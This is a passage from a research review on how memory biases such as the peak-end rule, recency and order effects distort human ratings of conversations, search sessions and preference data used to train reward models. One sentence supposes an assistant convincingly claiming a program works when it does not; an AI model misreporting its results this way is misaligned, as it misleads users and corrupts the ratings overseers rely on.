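Two features of the study limit how far it applies to conversations. People reported their feelings a day later, so the ratings of single episodes also came from memory. A day is also a loose collection of events, many of them unrelated. Miron-Shatz left open whether the findings would extend to events linked by a goal, as they are in many conversations with an assistant.

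Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film from the viewpoint of an android. Two scientists welcome the android to life, but one later kills the other and switches the android off. Students retold the story, rated how pleasant and how arousing the film was overall, and then rated each of the roughly 11 segments in their retelling. About a week later, they gave overall ratings again.

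The table gives the share of variation in the overall ratings that each measure explained by itself. A dash marks measures that did not predict the rating reliably:

| Overall rating | Average | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, straight after | 29.3% | 41.9% | – | – |
| Pleasantness, a week later | 46.2% | 24.2% | – | 29.1% |
| Arousal, straight after | 47.2% | 21.6% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
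| Arousal, a week later | 44.3% | 43.6% | 34.7% | 44.2% |

The average was the best predictor in three of the four rows, though in the last row its lead over the peak-end score was negligible. The most pleasant segment was the best predictor in the other row, where people rated how good the experience was as soon as it ended. Of the four ratings, this one most resembles ordinary feedback on a conversation.

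Strijbosch and colleagues' data are too limited to support their broad conclusion that the peak-end rule doesn't generalise to richer, more realistic experiences. With 40 people, even large differences between the percentages could be partly due to chance. The researchers tested each measure separately, so they didn't find out what the peak adds to the average. They also acknowledge that they collected the segment ratings after the overall rating, and a student who had just called the film pleasant may have rated its parts more kindly.

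### Good peaks and bad peaks

The rule also doesn't make clear which moment is the peak when an experience has both good and bad parts, as the film did. In an experience that is painful throughout, the most intense moment is the worst one. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), the best segment of the film averaged 7.3, the worst 2.4 and the last 3.8. The formula gives 5.5 if the peak is the best segment and 3.1 if it is the worst. Students' actual ratings averaged 5.9 straight after the film and 5.1 a week later, much closer to 5.5 than to 3.1.

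Other evidence suggests that bad moments affect people's judgments more than good ones. Miron-Shatz also asked people whether they had had a wonderful or an awful moment the day before. Awful moments affected their view of the day, but wonderful ones did so only occasionally. Both had more effect when people judged the day comparatively than when they judged it in absolute terms. This result may be relevant to preference data, which consist largely of comparisons, but comparing days from memory is very different from comparing two answers on a screen.

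Scharbert and colleagues found that people exaggerated unpleasant feelings more than pleasant ones when recalling them. Remembered happiness over the four weeks exceeded the average of people's momentary ratings by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 1.20 for anxiety and 1.13 for stress. These two gaps shrank to 0.67 and 0.46 when people estimated their average response, but remained larger than the gap for happiness. Peaks also influenced recalled anxiety more than endings did. A few very anxious moments could explain part of the exaggeration, although the comparison of averages can't establish that.

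In the film study, by contrast, the best segment reliably predicted how pleasant the film seemed afterwards, but the worst did not. Students may have enjoyed the film's violent scene as drama, whereas people seldom enjoy an awful moment in their own day. A failed answer from an assistant is more like the awful moment, because the user has to deal with the consequences.

The peak-end rule may also fit unpleasant experiences better than pleasant ones for reasons other than memory. Reviewing when the effect tends to appear, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* that negative feelings more often have a distinct extreme, and that unpleasant experiences tend to have a definite end, while pleasant ones often trail off. The evidence for pleasant experiences is thinner and less consistent. A study of meals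 that they cite found clear duration neglect but hardly any effect of peaks or endings.

### Learning words with an app

*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026) is the closest of these studies to ordinary software use. In its first experiment, 32 students in China used a phone app to learn either four or eight English words. They then saw a completion page and a final page where they checked in for the day. Afterwards, each student rated every page while watching a recording of their screen, then rated the experience as a whole.

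Overall ratings correlated at 0.761 with the peak-end score but only 0.314 with the mean of the page ratings. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and it is far larger than any found in the studies of happiness or mental effort. But it was clear only among the 16 students who learned eight words. Among the 16 who learned four, the correlations were 0.566 and 0.217, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

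The replay is a more serious problem. Students reconstructed their page ratings just before giving the overall rating, so the last thing they saw before the overall rating was the final page, for the second time. They may also have wanted the overall rating to agree with the page ratings they remembered best. The procedure could therefore have strengthened the pattern it was meant to measure.

The eight-word task took longer (115 seconds against 61) but received a similar overall rating (6.69 against 7.00 on a nine-point scale). Xie and Li are cautious about calling this duration neglect. The longer task also involved more work and more learning, and 16 people in each group may have been too few to detect a real difference.

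Their second experiment is more informative about causes because it changed particular pages. Another 56 students all learned eight words, in four groups of 14. Some saw a version with warmer colours and cartoon-like characters on the completion page, the check-in page or both. The scale ran from −4 to 4. For comparison, the middle column applies the peak-end formula to the average ratings of the two pages, counting whichever page scored higher as the peak:

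| Redesigned pages | Peak-end score | Actual overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| Completion page | 2.51 | 2.60 |
| Check-in page | 2.82 | 2.69 |
| Both | 3.09 | 2.87 |

Redesigning one page raised the overall rating by a point or slightly more, but redesigning both added very little beyond that. Xie and Li describe this as an interaction between the two changes. The peak-end formula can produce some of this effect without a separate interaction, because a much improved last page can become the peak as well as the end and so count twice. The comparison is rough, since the page averages combine several groups and a student's real peak may have been on another page.

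The experiment can't separate the effect of a peak from that of recency. The completion page came just before the check-in page, so both changes fell near the end of the task. Xie and Li chose the completion page as the likely peak because 6 of 16 students in the first experiment gave it their highest rating. Redesigning a page in the middle would have better tested whether a peak matters wherever it comes. The experiment does show that changing the decoration on one late page can noticeably raise the rating of a two-minute task.

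People's views of a task also depend on whether they think it went well. In Hsu and colleagues' arithmetic study, peak and end discomfort together explained only 5% of the variation in willingness to do the task again, and only the end had a reliable effect. How well people thought they had done explained another 8 percentage points, while their actual accuracy had no reliable additional effect. A user who wrongly believes that an assistant has solved the problem might likewise rate it highly for reasons unrelated to peaks or endings.

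### Which conditions a conversation meets

The review by Li and colleagues suggests that the peak-end rule performs better relative to averaging as feelings become more intense and an experience divides more clearly into parts. Conversations with an assistant divide clearly into turns, each with its own success or failure, but they mostly don't involve intense feelings. A request for a recipe or a summary rarely stirs strong feelings, though a lost file or an hour of failed attempts to fix a program can.

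Li and colleagues' own study examined a similarly mild exchange, a visit to a doctor, and shows how hard such cases are to test. Among 324 patients, trust in the doctor correlated at 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of the consultation itself and 0.83 with their rating of its high points. Patients answered everything in one questionnaire, so a generally good impression could have raised all three correlations. A survey that asks users about the best and last parts of a conversation would have the same weakness.

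The peak-end effect is likely to be stronger when an app asks for a rating as soon as a conversation ends, because the influence of peaks and endings seems to fade over weeks. But the conversation may not have a recognisable ending. A coding conversation can end when the program finally runs, whereas a casual chat may simply stop, and the user may not know which answer is the last until they have left.

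Duration neglect may not hold either. Li and colleagues note that length matters again when something draws attention to it, or when people see the experience as a single extended event. Someone with a deadline who waits through several slow answers will probably remember how long they took.

People who know they will have to give a verdict can form one as they go along, and so rely less on what they recall later. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) showed participants sequences of seven numbers. Each sequence was worth the average of its numbers in a fictional currency. Participants who knew they would only have to recall the numbers got 61% of them right. Those who knew they might be asked to value the sequence instead got 50% right, apparently because they had divided their attention between remembering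 and judging. In earlier work by the same group, only a few people based their valuations purely on recall, while most kept something like a running average or combined it with memory.

Raters may find it harder to keep a running judgment of a conversation than of a series of numbers, because the quality of advice is harder to average. Still, a paid annotator who expects to rate every conversation has more reason to try than a user who gets an unexpected request. The peak-end effect is most likely when a user has struggled with a program for an hour, finally sees it run and is immediately asked for a rating, and least likely when an annotator works through a calm exchange about recipes knowing that a score is due at the end.

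## Ratings of whole conversations and search sessions

To learn what shapes people's ratings of whole exchanges, researchers have asked the same person to give a rating after every turn and another for the whole. They have done this with chatbots that are now several years old and with search sessions, each a series of queries made for one purpose. In both kinds of study, ratings of the last part tracked the overall rating especially closely. This could be a recency effect, but the last part is also where people tend to find out whether they got what they came for.

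### Estimating the weight of each turn

Suppose that users rate each of six turns and then the whole conversation. With enough conversations, a regression can estimate how much each turn contributes:

overall rating = a + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₆t₆

Here t₁ to t₆ are the momentary ratings, a is a constant, and w₁ to w₆ are the weights that best reproduce the overall ratings. If users average their momentary ratings, the six weights will be about equal. A recency effect raises w₆ and a primacy effect raises w₁. The equation has no term for a peak, which may fall on any turn.

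w₆ can be large even when users forget nothing. For example, users might remember every turn but base the overall rating solely on whether the task succeeded. If success correlates at 0.8 with the last turn's rating and at 0.3 with an earlier turn's rating, and the two ratings are related only through success, a regression of the overall rating on both gives the last turn a standardised weight of 0.77 and the earlier turn 0.11. The last turn then seems to count about seven times as much.

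### Six turns with a chatbot

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to four chatbots, all far weaker than today's assistants. The main one was BlenderBot, a Facebook system trained on Reddit discussions and then on example conversations. The others were a version without a minimum answer length, a much smaller version, and a version trained only on Reddit.

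In a study by Smith and colleagues, paid workers chatted with one chatbot at a time while playing a character. Every conversation began with "Hi!" and ended after six messages from each side. Workers marked whether each chatbot message was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on three corresponding questions. The researchers averaged across the three questions and regressed the final rating on the six turn ratings. Later turns generally received larger weights, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias.

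Success and failure can't easily explain this result. Workers had no task to complete, so the last turn could not show whether they had succeeded. The conversations also had a fixed length, so workers could not make a bad answer the last one by quitting after it.

But the early turns consisted largely of greetings, which show little about quality. On the preference question, workers approved of 67% of first messages from both the full BlenderBot and the Reddit-only version. By the sixth turn, they approved of 70% of messages from the full version and 46% from the Reddit-only one. A final rating that reflected the chatbot's general quality would therefore tend to agree more with the later turn ratings, even if the worker had no memory bias.

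Workers also gave both kinds of rating on one screen, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge may have made the ratings more alike. Someone who had just judged the sixth message could easily carry that judgment over to the whole conversation. Workers had little to forget in six short messages, so any recency effect probably arose when they combined their impressions. The sample was also small for estimating six separate weights, with an average of 68 final ratings per chatbot and about 270 in all.

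The study also compared how well different kinds of judgment separate a better chatbot from a worse one. Besides collecting ratings, the researchers had workers choose between two chatbots' replies at every turn of a conversation. They also had workers read two finished conversations and choose between the chatbots. The table shows how often the full BlenderBot came out ahead on the preference question. The researchers expected it to be the best of the four, so they took a higher figure as a sign of a more sensitive method.

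| BlenderBot against | Choice at every turn | Choice between whole conversations | Ratings of turns | Rating of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum answer length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Reddit-only version | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing at every turn worked best for comparing BlenderBot with the Reddit-only version. BlenderBot won 93% of the time by this method, and 70% when raters compared whole conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious during a conversation but easier to miss when reading it afterwards. Part of the gap comes from the method of counting, because the 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, excluding the first turn. It won 80% of all individual turns. Comparing whole conversations worked better for the smaller version, where the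 differences were slight.

The last two columns are more relevant to memory because the same workers gave both ratings of the same conversations. The final rating separated the chatbots better than the turn ratings did for all three pairs and on all three questions. However, it had the advantage of a five-point scale, while workers could only approve or disapprove of each turn. Its results also varied more from one batch of ratings to another. Still, if workers gave extra weight to the last turns, they could pick out the better chatbot anyway, presumably because a chatbot that ended well had also done well earlier.

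### Voice conversations and a polite goodbye

An earlier analysis used many more conversations but had no turn ratings. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes a partly scripted chatbot that a university team entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for casual conversation on its voice devices. The team trained a neural network on 15,576 conversations from the competition to predict the user's rating from the text. The typical error (the root mean squared error) was 1.44 points when the network had only the first half of a conversation, 1.24 with only the second half and 1.04 with the whole.

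The squared error was 26% lower with the second half of the conversation than with the first. It fell by another 30% with the whole conversation, which suggests that the first half also affected users' ratings. These comparisons are rough because Larionov and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the network for each half. A network trained on complete conversations would probably do worse on either half.

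They also point out that the first half was more structured, which may have given the network less information. And if a breakdown makes a user quit, it comes at the end. The second half will therefore be more useful to a network that has learned to recognise breakdowns, regardless of what users remember.

Another of the team's findings came closer to an experiment on how endings affect ratings. Under the competition's rules, the chatbot had to stop at once when Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to leave. The software missed many such requests, so the team added a script for these cases, in which the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to stop and exchanged pleasantries. Users rated conversations with this goodbye 11% higher than those that ended abruptly, a difference of at most half a point on a scale with a maximum of 5.

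Larionov and colleagues regard the two groups of conversations as otherwise indistinguishable and credit the pleasant ending for the higher ratings. A goodbye can't improve the answers that came before it, so the result suggests that endings matter. But the ending depended on how the user asked to leave, not on random assignment, and a user who just says "stop" may already be more annoyed. An abrupt ending is also a real flaw, and a rater who could see the whole transcript might mark it down too.

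The user's mood made a much larger difference. People who said at the start that they felt great gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher than people who said they were unhappy. A good mood could raise every turn rating and the overall rating together, so a regression that omits mood may overstate how much particular turns affect the overall rating.

### The last query in a search session

Search researchers needed a formula to combine the quality of each query's results into a score for the whole session. Many formulas gave later queries less weight, following the cascade hypothesis that users pay less attention to them. A recency effect would require giving later queries more weight.

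In *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics*, Mengyang Liu and colleagues (2018) gave people complex search tasks in a laboratory and asked them to judge the documents, the queries and the session. Satisfaction with a query depended mainly on the most useful document they had clicked, and satisfaction with the session on the most recent queries. The first result resembles a peak effect, but a simpler explanation is that one document that answers the question makes the others unnecessary.

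The same group's follow-up, *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019), again found that session satisfaction correlated most with the rating of the last query, and also that people's rating of each query was partly influenced by the others. This is a problem for any study that relies on such ratings, because if a rating of the fifth query already includes relief or disappointment about the first four, it will predict the session rating well even when the user weighs all five equally.

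Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Cascade or Recency*, combined the two ideas in one formula. In simplified form, a session of M queries gets the sum of this quantity over all its queries:

e^(−λ(M − m)) × d^(m − 1) × sₘ

Here sₘ is the quality of the results for query m. The factor d is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later queries, as the cascade hypothesis requires. The parameter λ sets the strength of the recency effect, which disappears at λ = 0. With d = 1 and λ = 0.69, each query counts half as much as the one after it.

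In Zhang and colleagues' tests, formulas of this kind matched users' satisfaction better than earlier ones. The strength of the recency effect varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task. Memory could explain some of this variation, because a long and complicated search is harder to remember. But the outcome of a hard search is also less certain, so its last query provides more information about whether the search succeeded.

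Chen, Dou and Mao (2024), in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation*, tested an alternative to recency weighting on 994 sessions from a field study of everyday searching. Their formula gives more credit to what users find early. It compares each session with an ideal one in which the user finds every useful document at the start, and it penalises the time spent rewording queries, which averaged 206 seconds per rewording. Its scores had a correlation of 0.361 with satisfaction, compared with 0.351 for a recency-weighted formula and 0.315 for a similar one that averaged over the queries without recency weights.

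The difference between 0.351 and 0.361 is too small to show which formula is better, and both leave most of the variation in satisfaction unexplained. But wasted effort evidently predicts satisfaction about as well as recency does. Their effects are hard to separate because a search that ends badly has often taken several attempts.

An earlier study by Jiang and Allan (2016), *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, also connects the last query with difficulty. Twenty people completed 80 sessions and rated their own performance and the difficulty of each task. The researchers scored every query by the relevance of its results and calculated how closely different scores followed those ratings:

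| Query score | Correlation with self-rated performance | Correlation with task difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.227 | −0.156 |
| Last query | 0.354 | −0.419 |
| Best query | 0.204 | −0.177 |
| Worst query | 0.358 | −0.379 |
| Mean of all queries | 0.320 | −0.302 |

The last and worst queries predicted people's view of their performance slightly better than the mean did, but with 80 sessions these differences could easily be due to chance. The last query's strongest correlation was with difficulty, so people may have rated themselves poorly after a bad final query because the task was hard and they had not completed it. The weak result for the best query fits other evidence that bad moments influence judgments more than good ones.

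### Why people stop when they do

Users of search engines and assistants choose when to stop, many because they have what they need and others because they lost patience. The last turn is therefore likely to be unusually good or unusually bad, which can create an apparent recency effect even among users who weight every turn equally in their overall rating.

Suppose a user's overall rating is the average of six uncorrelated turn ratings. The first five ratings each have a standard deviation of 1, but the last has a standard deviation of 2 because people leave when they are delighted or fed up. The last turn's rating then correlates at 0.67 with the overall rating, and each of the others at 0.33. A regression on the raw ratings would correctly weight all six turns equally, but a comparison of simple correlations, like Jiang and Allan's, would make the last turn look twice as important.

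A last turn in which a program finally runs deserves extra weight, even from a rater who can see the whole transcript, and the regression does not account for this. The extra weight distorts the rating if the assistant convincingly claims success and the user rates the conversation before discovering that the program doesn't work.

### Expectations

A rating also depends on what the user expected. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker member of the same family. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

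Before the tasks, people who had seen an exaggerated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen an understated one. Using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and the description had no reliable effect on it.

People's impressions rose or fell according to whether the model had met their expectations, with standardised weights of 0.47 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.50 for intelligence. The quality of their work had almost no connection with these changes (−0.01 and 0.11). The result for quality is less secure than it looks, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human judges. Noise of this kind pulls a weight towards zero. The strong association with expectations is unsurprising, since saying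 that a model exceeded one's expectations is close to saying that one's opinion of it has risen. The effect of the description on first impressions is better established, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random.

The effects of expectations can look like memory effects. A flattering introduction that still influences the final rating looks like a primacy effect. An excellent first answer can also raise the user's standards, so that a later failure disappoints them more than it would have at the start, which looks like a recency effect. In the experiment, whether the model met expectations on the last task was the strongest predictor of the change in impressions. But everyone did the acronyms last, and this was also the most open-ended task, so Morabito and colleagues can't tell whether its position or its content was responsible.

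### Conversations with recent assistants

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) has the largest recent dataset on the order of events. Participants held about 2,100 conversations with a current assistant, averaging 8.7 turns, and rated their satisfaction with each on a five-point scale. The researchers converted every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between messages.

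Satisfaction was highest when a poor first answer was followed by a stable conversation, and lowest when a strong first answer was followed by an erratic one. A recency effect would produce this pattern, but so would expectations set by the first answer. Gooding and Grefenstette suggest the latter explanation when they call the second case a broken promise.

The measurements are too indirect to decide between the two. A first answer counts as "poor" here if its meaning is far from that of the user's first message, but a good answer need not resemble the request. In the same data, conversations received higher ratings when the assistant's final response was further from the user's stated goal, which would be strange if distance reliably indicated a poor answer. Participants did not rate individual turns, so there is no independent check on this measure.

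Some of the fitted effects are also implausibly large. The largest, for users who stay on one subject while the answers become less relevant, is 12 points on a scale that spans only 4. Part of the fitted pattern must therefore describe combinations that few or no real conversations contained.

Longer conversations received lower ratings, contrary to what duration neglect would predict. Each extra turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower, so a ten-turn conversation would score roughly 0.4 points below a five-turn one. Users may have remembered how long they spent, or the conversations may have been long because the assistant kept failing.

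The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* has the turn ratings that this dataset lacks. The researchers suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, and that a rating of the whole conversation cannot identify them. But they used the turn ratings to test an automatic evaluator and did not examine which turns affect the overall rating. The regression needs both kinds of rating from the same users, and each of these two datasets on recent assistants has only one.

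### Moving the same error

Even with both kinds of rating, a regression could not separate the effects of memory from those of outcomes and expectations. An experiment could, by moving the same error to different turns and keeping everything else the same. Participants might plan a journey over ten turns with a scripted assistant that gives a wrong museum opening time and corrects it in the next turn. The error would come in the second turn for some participants and the eighth for others. No other turn depends on the opening time, so the conversation makes sense either way.

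Every participant receives the same introduction to the assistant and the same correct itinerary at the end. Before rating, they also see independent confirmation that the itinerary is right, because a late error might otherwise reasonably make them doubt it. Nobody can leave early, so everyone sees the same last turn.

Half the participants in each group rate the conversation after it has disappeared from the screen. The other half first reread the whole transcript and keep it in view while they rate. The researchers then compare the extra cost of a late error in the two conditions:

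memory effect = (early − late, from memory) − (early − late, in full view)

Here "early" and "late" stand for the average ratings of conversations with an early or a late error. Suppose the averages are 4.1 and 3.6 when people rate from memory, but 4.0 and 3.8 when they rate with the full conversation in view. A late error then lowers the average rating by 0.5 points more than an early one from memory, but by only 0.2 more in full view, so the memory effect is 0.3. The remaining 0.2 could come from expectations, or from a considered judgment that late mistakes are worse. If people cared only about the outcome, the position of the error would make no difference in either condition.

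The calculation treats any error that rereading corrects as a memory error, including errors caused by inattention during the conversation. Varying the delay before the rating would help isolate forgetting, which should increase with time.

Adding a group with the error in the middle would help distinguish a recency effect from a peak effect. If the error lowers the rating of one turn in ten by 3 points, a rater who averages the turns will lower the overall rating by 0.3, wherever the error occurs. With a recency effect, the error would lower the overall rating more if it came towards the end. With a peak effect, it would lower the rating by more than 0.3 even in the middle, because it stands out.

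Such an experiment would need many participants. Final ratings in Smith and colleagues' study had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3. With a standard deviation of 1 and one conversation per person, the experiment would need about 125 people in each of the four main groups, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a memory effect of half a point. For an effect of 0.2 points, the total rises to about 3,100, more than eleven times the number of conversations in Smith and colleagues' regression.

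## Choosing between two answers or two recorded behaviours

When a rater compares two answers side by side, both usually follow the same conversation. If the rater remembers that conversation too fondly, both answers benefit equally, so the gap between their scores stays the same.

The error does not cancel out if the rater forgets something that matters to only one answer. Suppose the user mentioned in the first turn that they are vegetarian. A rater who has forgotten this may judge a chicken recipe to be as good as a lentil one.

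Raters also have to read one answer before the other, may skim long answers, and may still be thinking about the previous pair. Any of these can affect their choice, even when both answers are on the screen.

### Order effects in human raters

If the answer that people read second makes a stronger impression, it should win more often than the first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a small lean towards the second answer in data that Nvidia collected for training reward models. For most pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer separately, then chose between the two and said how strong their preference was. Their combined verdict favoured the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Most of the difference came from slight preferences.

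Excluding ties, the second answer won about 53% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.13 in the Bradley-Terry formula. An advantage of that size could decide a near tie but would rarely make a clearly worse answer win. Wang and colleagues suggest recency as a possible cause, but they also note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second answer by a similar amount (39.3% to 33.9%), as they would if the second answers really were better. However, annotators gave those ratings during the same task, so recency could have affected them too.

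Placing the answers in random order rules out the explanation based on stronger models. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) randomised the order of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness data, each judged by three people. They found no significant preference for either position (p = 0.593). Their test statistic corresponds to a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%, and with nearly 3,000 choices they would probably have detected a preference of three points.

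Their interface also made participants rely on memory more than an ordinary one would, because it blurred all the text except around the cursor, so nobody could see one answer while reading the other. Participants went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials and chose without rereading in the rest. Even so, reading order had no measurable effect. However, the answers averaged only about 135 words, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the items.

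Another way to test for an order effect is to show the same pair twice with the positions swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI evaluators, did this with a random 10% of pairs. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Some of the changes were presumably ordinary changes of mind, so position can explain only part of this small inconsistency. However, if the same person judged both copies, they may have remembered their first verdict and repeated it.

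An order effect adds little bias when the order is random. If 60% of raters prefer an answer and coming second gives it an advantage of 0.13, it wins 63% of the time when it comes second and 57% when it comes first, so the average is still 60%. The reward model can't learn the effect because its input doesn't include the answer's position. Order does bias the results when it is correlated with something else, such as which model wrote the answer. A developer who always displays the new model's answers second will slightly overrate that model.

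Order effects are often much larger when an AI model does the judging. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four AI judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges favoured the answer shown first on average, more strongly in English than in Hindi or Yoruba.

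These results are not evidence about human memory, because an AI judge receives both answers in full and its preference for one position comes from the way it processes text. It can also favour the opposite position from human raters, as the preference for first answers in *PRIMEAPE* shows. Not all AI judges have the problem, since the one in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the humans.

### Answers that raters don't finish

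Randomising the order of the answers can't correct a habit that depends on the text itself, such as neglecting the end of a long answer. De Langis and colleagues found that participants rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose. Many participants seem to have made up their minds partway through.

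In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with current assistants. They used webcams and mouse movements to track 59 paid workers as they asked questions about unfamiliar topics and read the replies. Workers gave the most attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and reread them, but spent longer on the opening of long answers and moved through the rest more slowly. Some workers barely read the answers. In side-by-side comparisons, workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

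A model that used only the question and the two answers predicted 55% of workers' choices correctly, and adding data on their gaze and mouse movements raised this to 64%. The further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. But they may have read on because they already liked the answer, so this doesn't show that finishing an answer would have changed their minds.

These reading patterns suggest that the last part of a long answer often gets too little weight because many raters never reach it. Under the peak-end rule, it would get extra weight. Raters may miss a serious error or an important warning at the end of an answer. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem if they all skipped the same passage. In de Langis and colleagues' data, people who agreed had read almost the same proportion of the words as people who disagreed (58% and 57%).

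A rater may even ignore one option completely. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other in random order, and records which one they accept. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second suggestion, because someone who accepts the first may never have looked at the second. This removes many careless choices, but the remaining data contain no wins for the first suggestion, so they can't show whether position matters. They also probably over-represent cases in which the first suggestion was obviously bad.

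### Carryover from the previous item

Raters usually judge many items in a row, and one judgment can influence the next. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (2015), Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz tested this with 400 queries from the Bing search engine and 220 professional assessors. Assessors labelled web pages as Bad, Good or Perfect matches for a query. One group saw only the target page for each query. Two other groups judged an anchor, which was a different page for the same query, before judging the target. Three people from each group judged every page, and the majority label counted.

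Assessors labelled the same target pages differently depending on the anchor. After a Good or Perfect anchor, they tended to repeat the label they had just given. After a Bad anchor, they were less likely to choose Bad than people who had seen no anchor. All three differences were statistically significant, and the effect was strongest for Good anchors.

Some of the repetition may have come from the assessors themselves, because a generous assessor tends to give both pages high labels. Using the majority of three labels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Differences in generosity can't explain the result for Bad anchors, however, because a strict assessor would tend to give Bad twice.

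An earlier study by Scholer and colleagues found the opposite pattern over a longer stretch. Assessors who saw many highly relevant pages at the start gave lower labels to later ones. Shokouhi and colleagues think both results can be right. A single good page may lead an assessor to expect another, while a long run of good pages raises the standard for later ones.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they felt more alert to objectivity and gave lower subjectivity scores to the texts that followed. This is one person's impression, but the researchers cite similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and offensive language.

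Carryover from earlier items is a smaller problem for choices than for ratings. If one pair leaves the rater in a generous mood, both answers in the next pair benefit and the gap between them stays the same. But earlier pairs can also change what the rater pays attention to. Someone who has just read four rambling answers may be unusually hard on the longer answer in the next pair. Showing each rater the pairs in a different random order stops this from consistently favouring the same answers.

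When raters score answer A and then answer B, comparing the two scores does not remove the first score's effect on the second. A pull towards the previous score narrows the gap between the scores, while a contrast effect widens it. Widening the gap would not change which answer wins, and narrowing it would do so only if the gap closed completely, but both would distort data on how much better the winner is.

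A displayed example can influence ratings much as a previous item can. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh asked 77 crowdworkers to score replies from three older chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. Participants could use any number they liked, but 41 of them saw a reference reply with a score of 100. These participants gave scores closer to 100 and generally agreed with one another more than the others did.

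Santhanam and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. It could also be a sensible use of the scale. Without a reference, one person's 50 may mean the same as another's 500, so an example worth 100 gives everyone a common unit. Either way, higher agreement does not prove that the judgments were better. The reference stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment tested the influence of a visible standard, not forgetting. Raters who only pick the better of two answers do not need such a scale.

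### Adding up reward over a clip

Developers also train robots and game-playing programs on human choices, but the raters often compare short recorded clips of behaviour. The robot or program, called the agent, takes a series of actions, and each action changes its situation, called the state. Training requires a reward for every step, but the rater gives only one verdict on each pair of clips. The standard solution is to use the total reward over a clip as its score in the Bradley-Terry model.

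In effect, this assumes that raters judge a clip by its total utility. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O*, a paper on learning from such clips, that most of the literature scores clips this way. The best-known language-model systems avoid the issue because they treat a whole answer as one step with a single reward, so there are no rewards to add up.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in a game where they knew the true rewards. A delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move takes away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. Participants learned the rules by playing, with the points presented as dollars. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives,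 and could also answer that the two were equally good or that they couldn't tell.

The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs of drives with the same difference in points, people tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's prospects more. The correlation was at least 0.3 at both of the point differences with enough suitable data to test. If participants had simply added up the points, where a drive began or ended would not have mattered among these pairs.

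### When the end matters for a good reason

A preference for drives that end well looks like a recency effect. Knox and colleagues explain it by supposing that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, including their consequences after the clip stops. They measure this with regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, as they do in the delivery game, the formula is:

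regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

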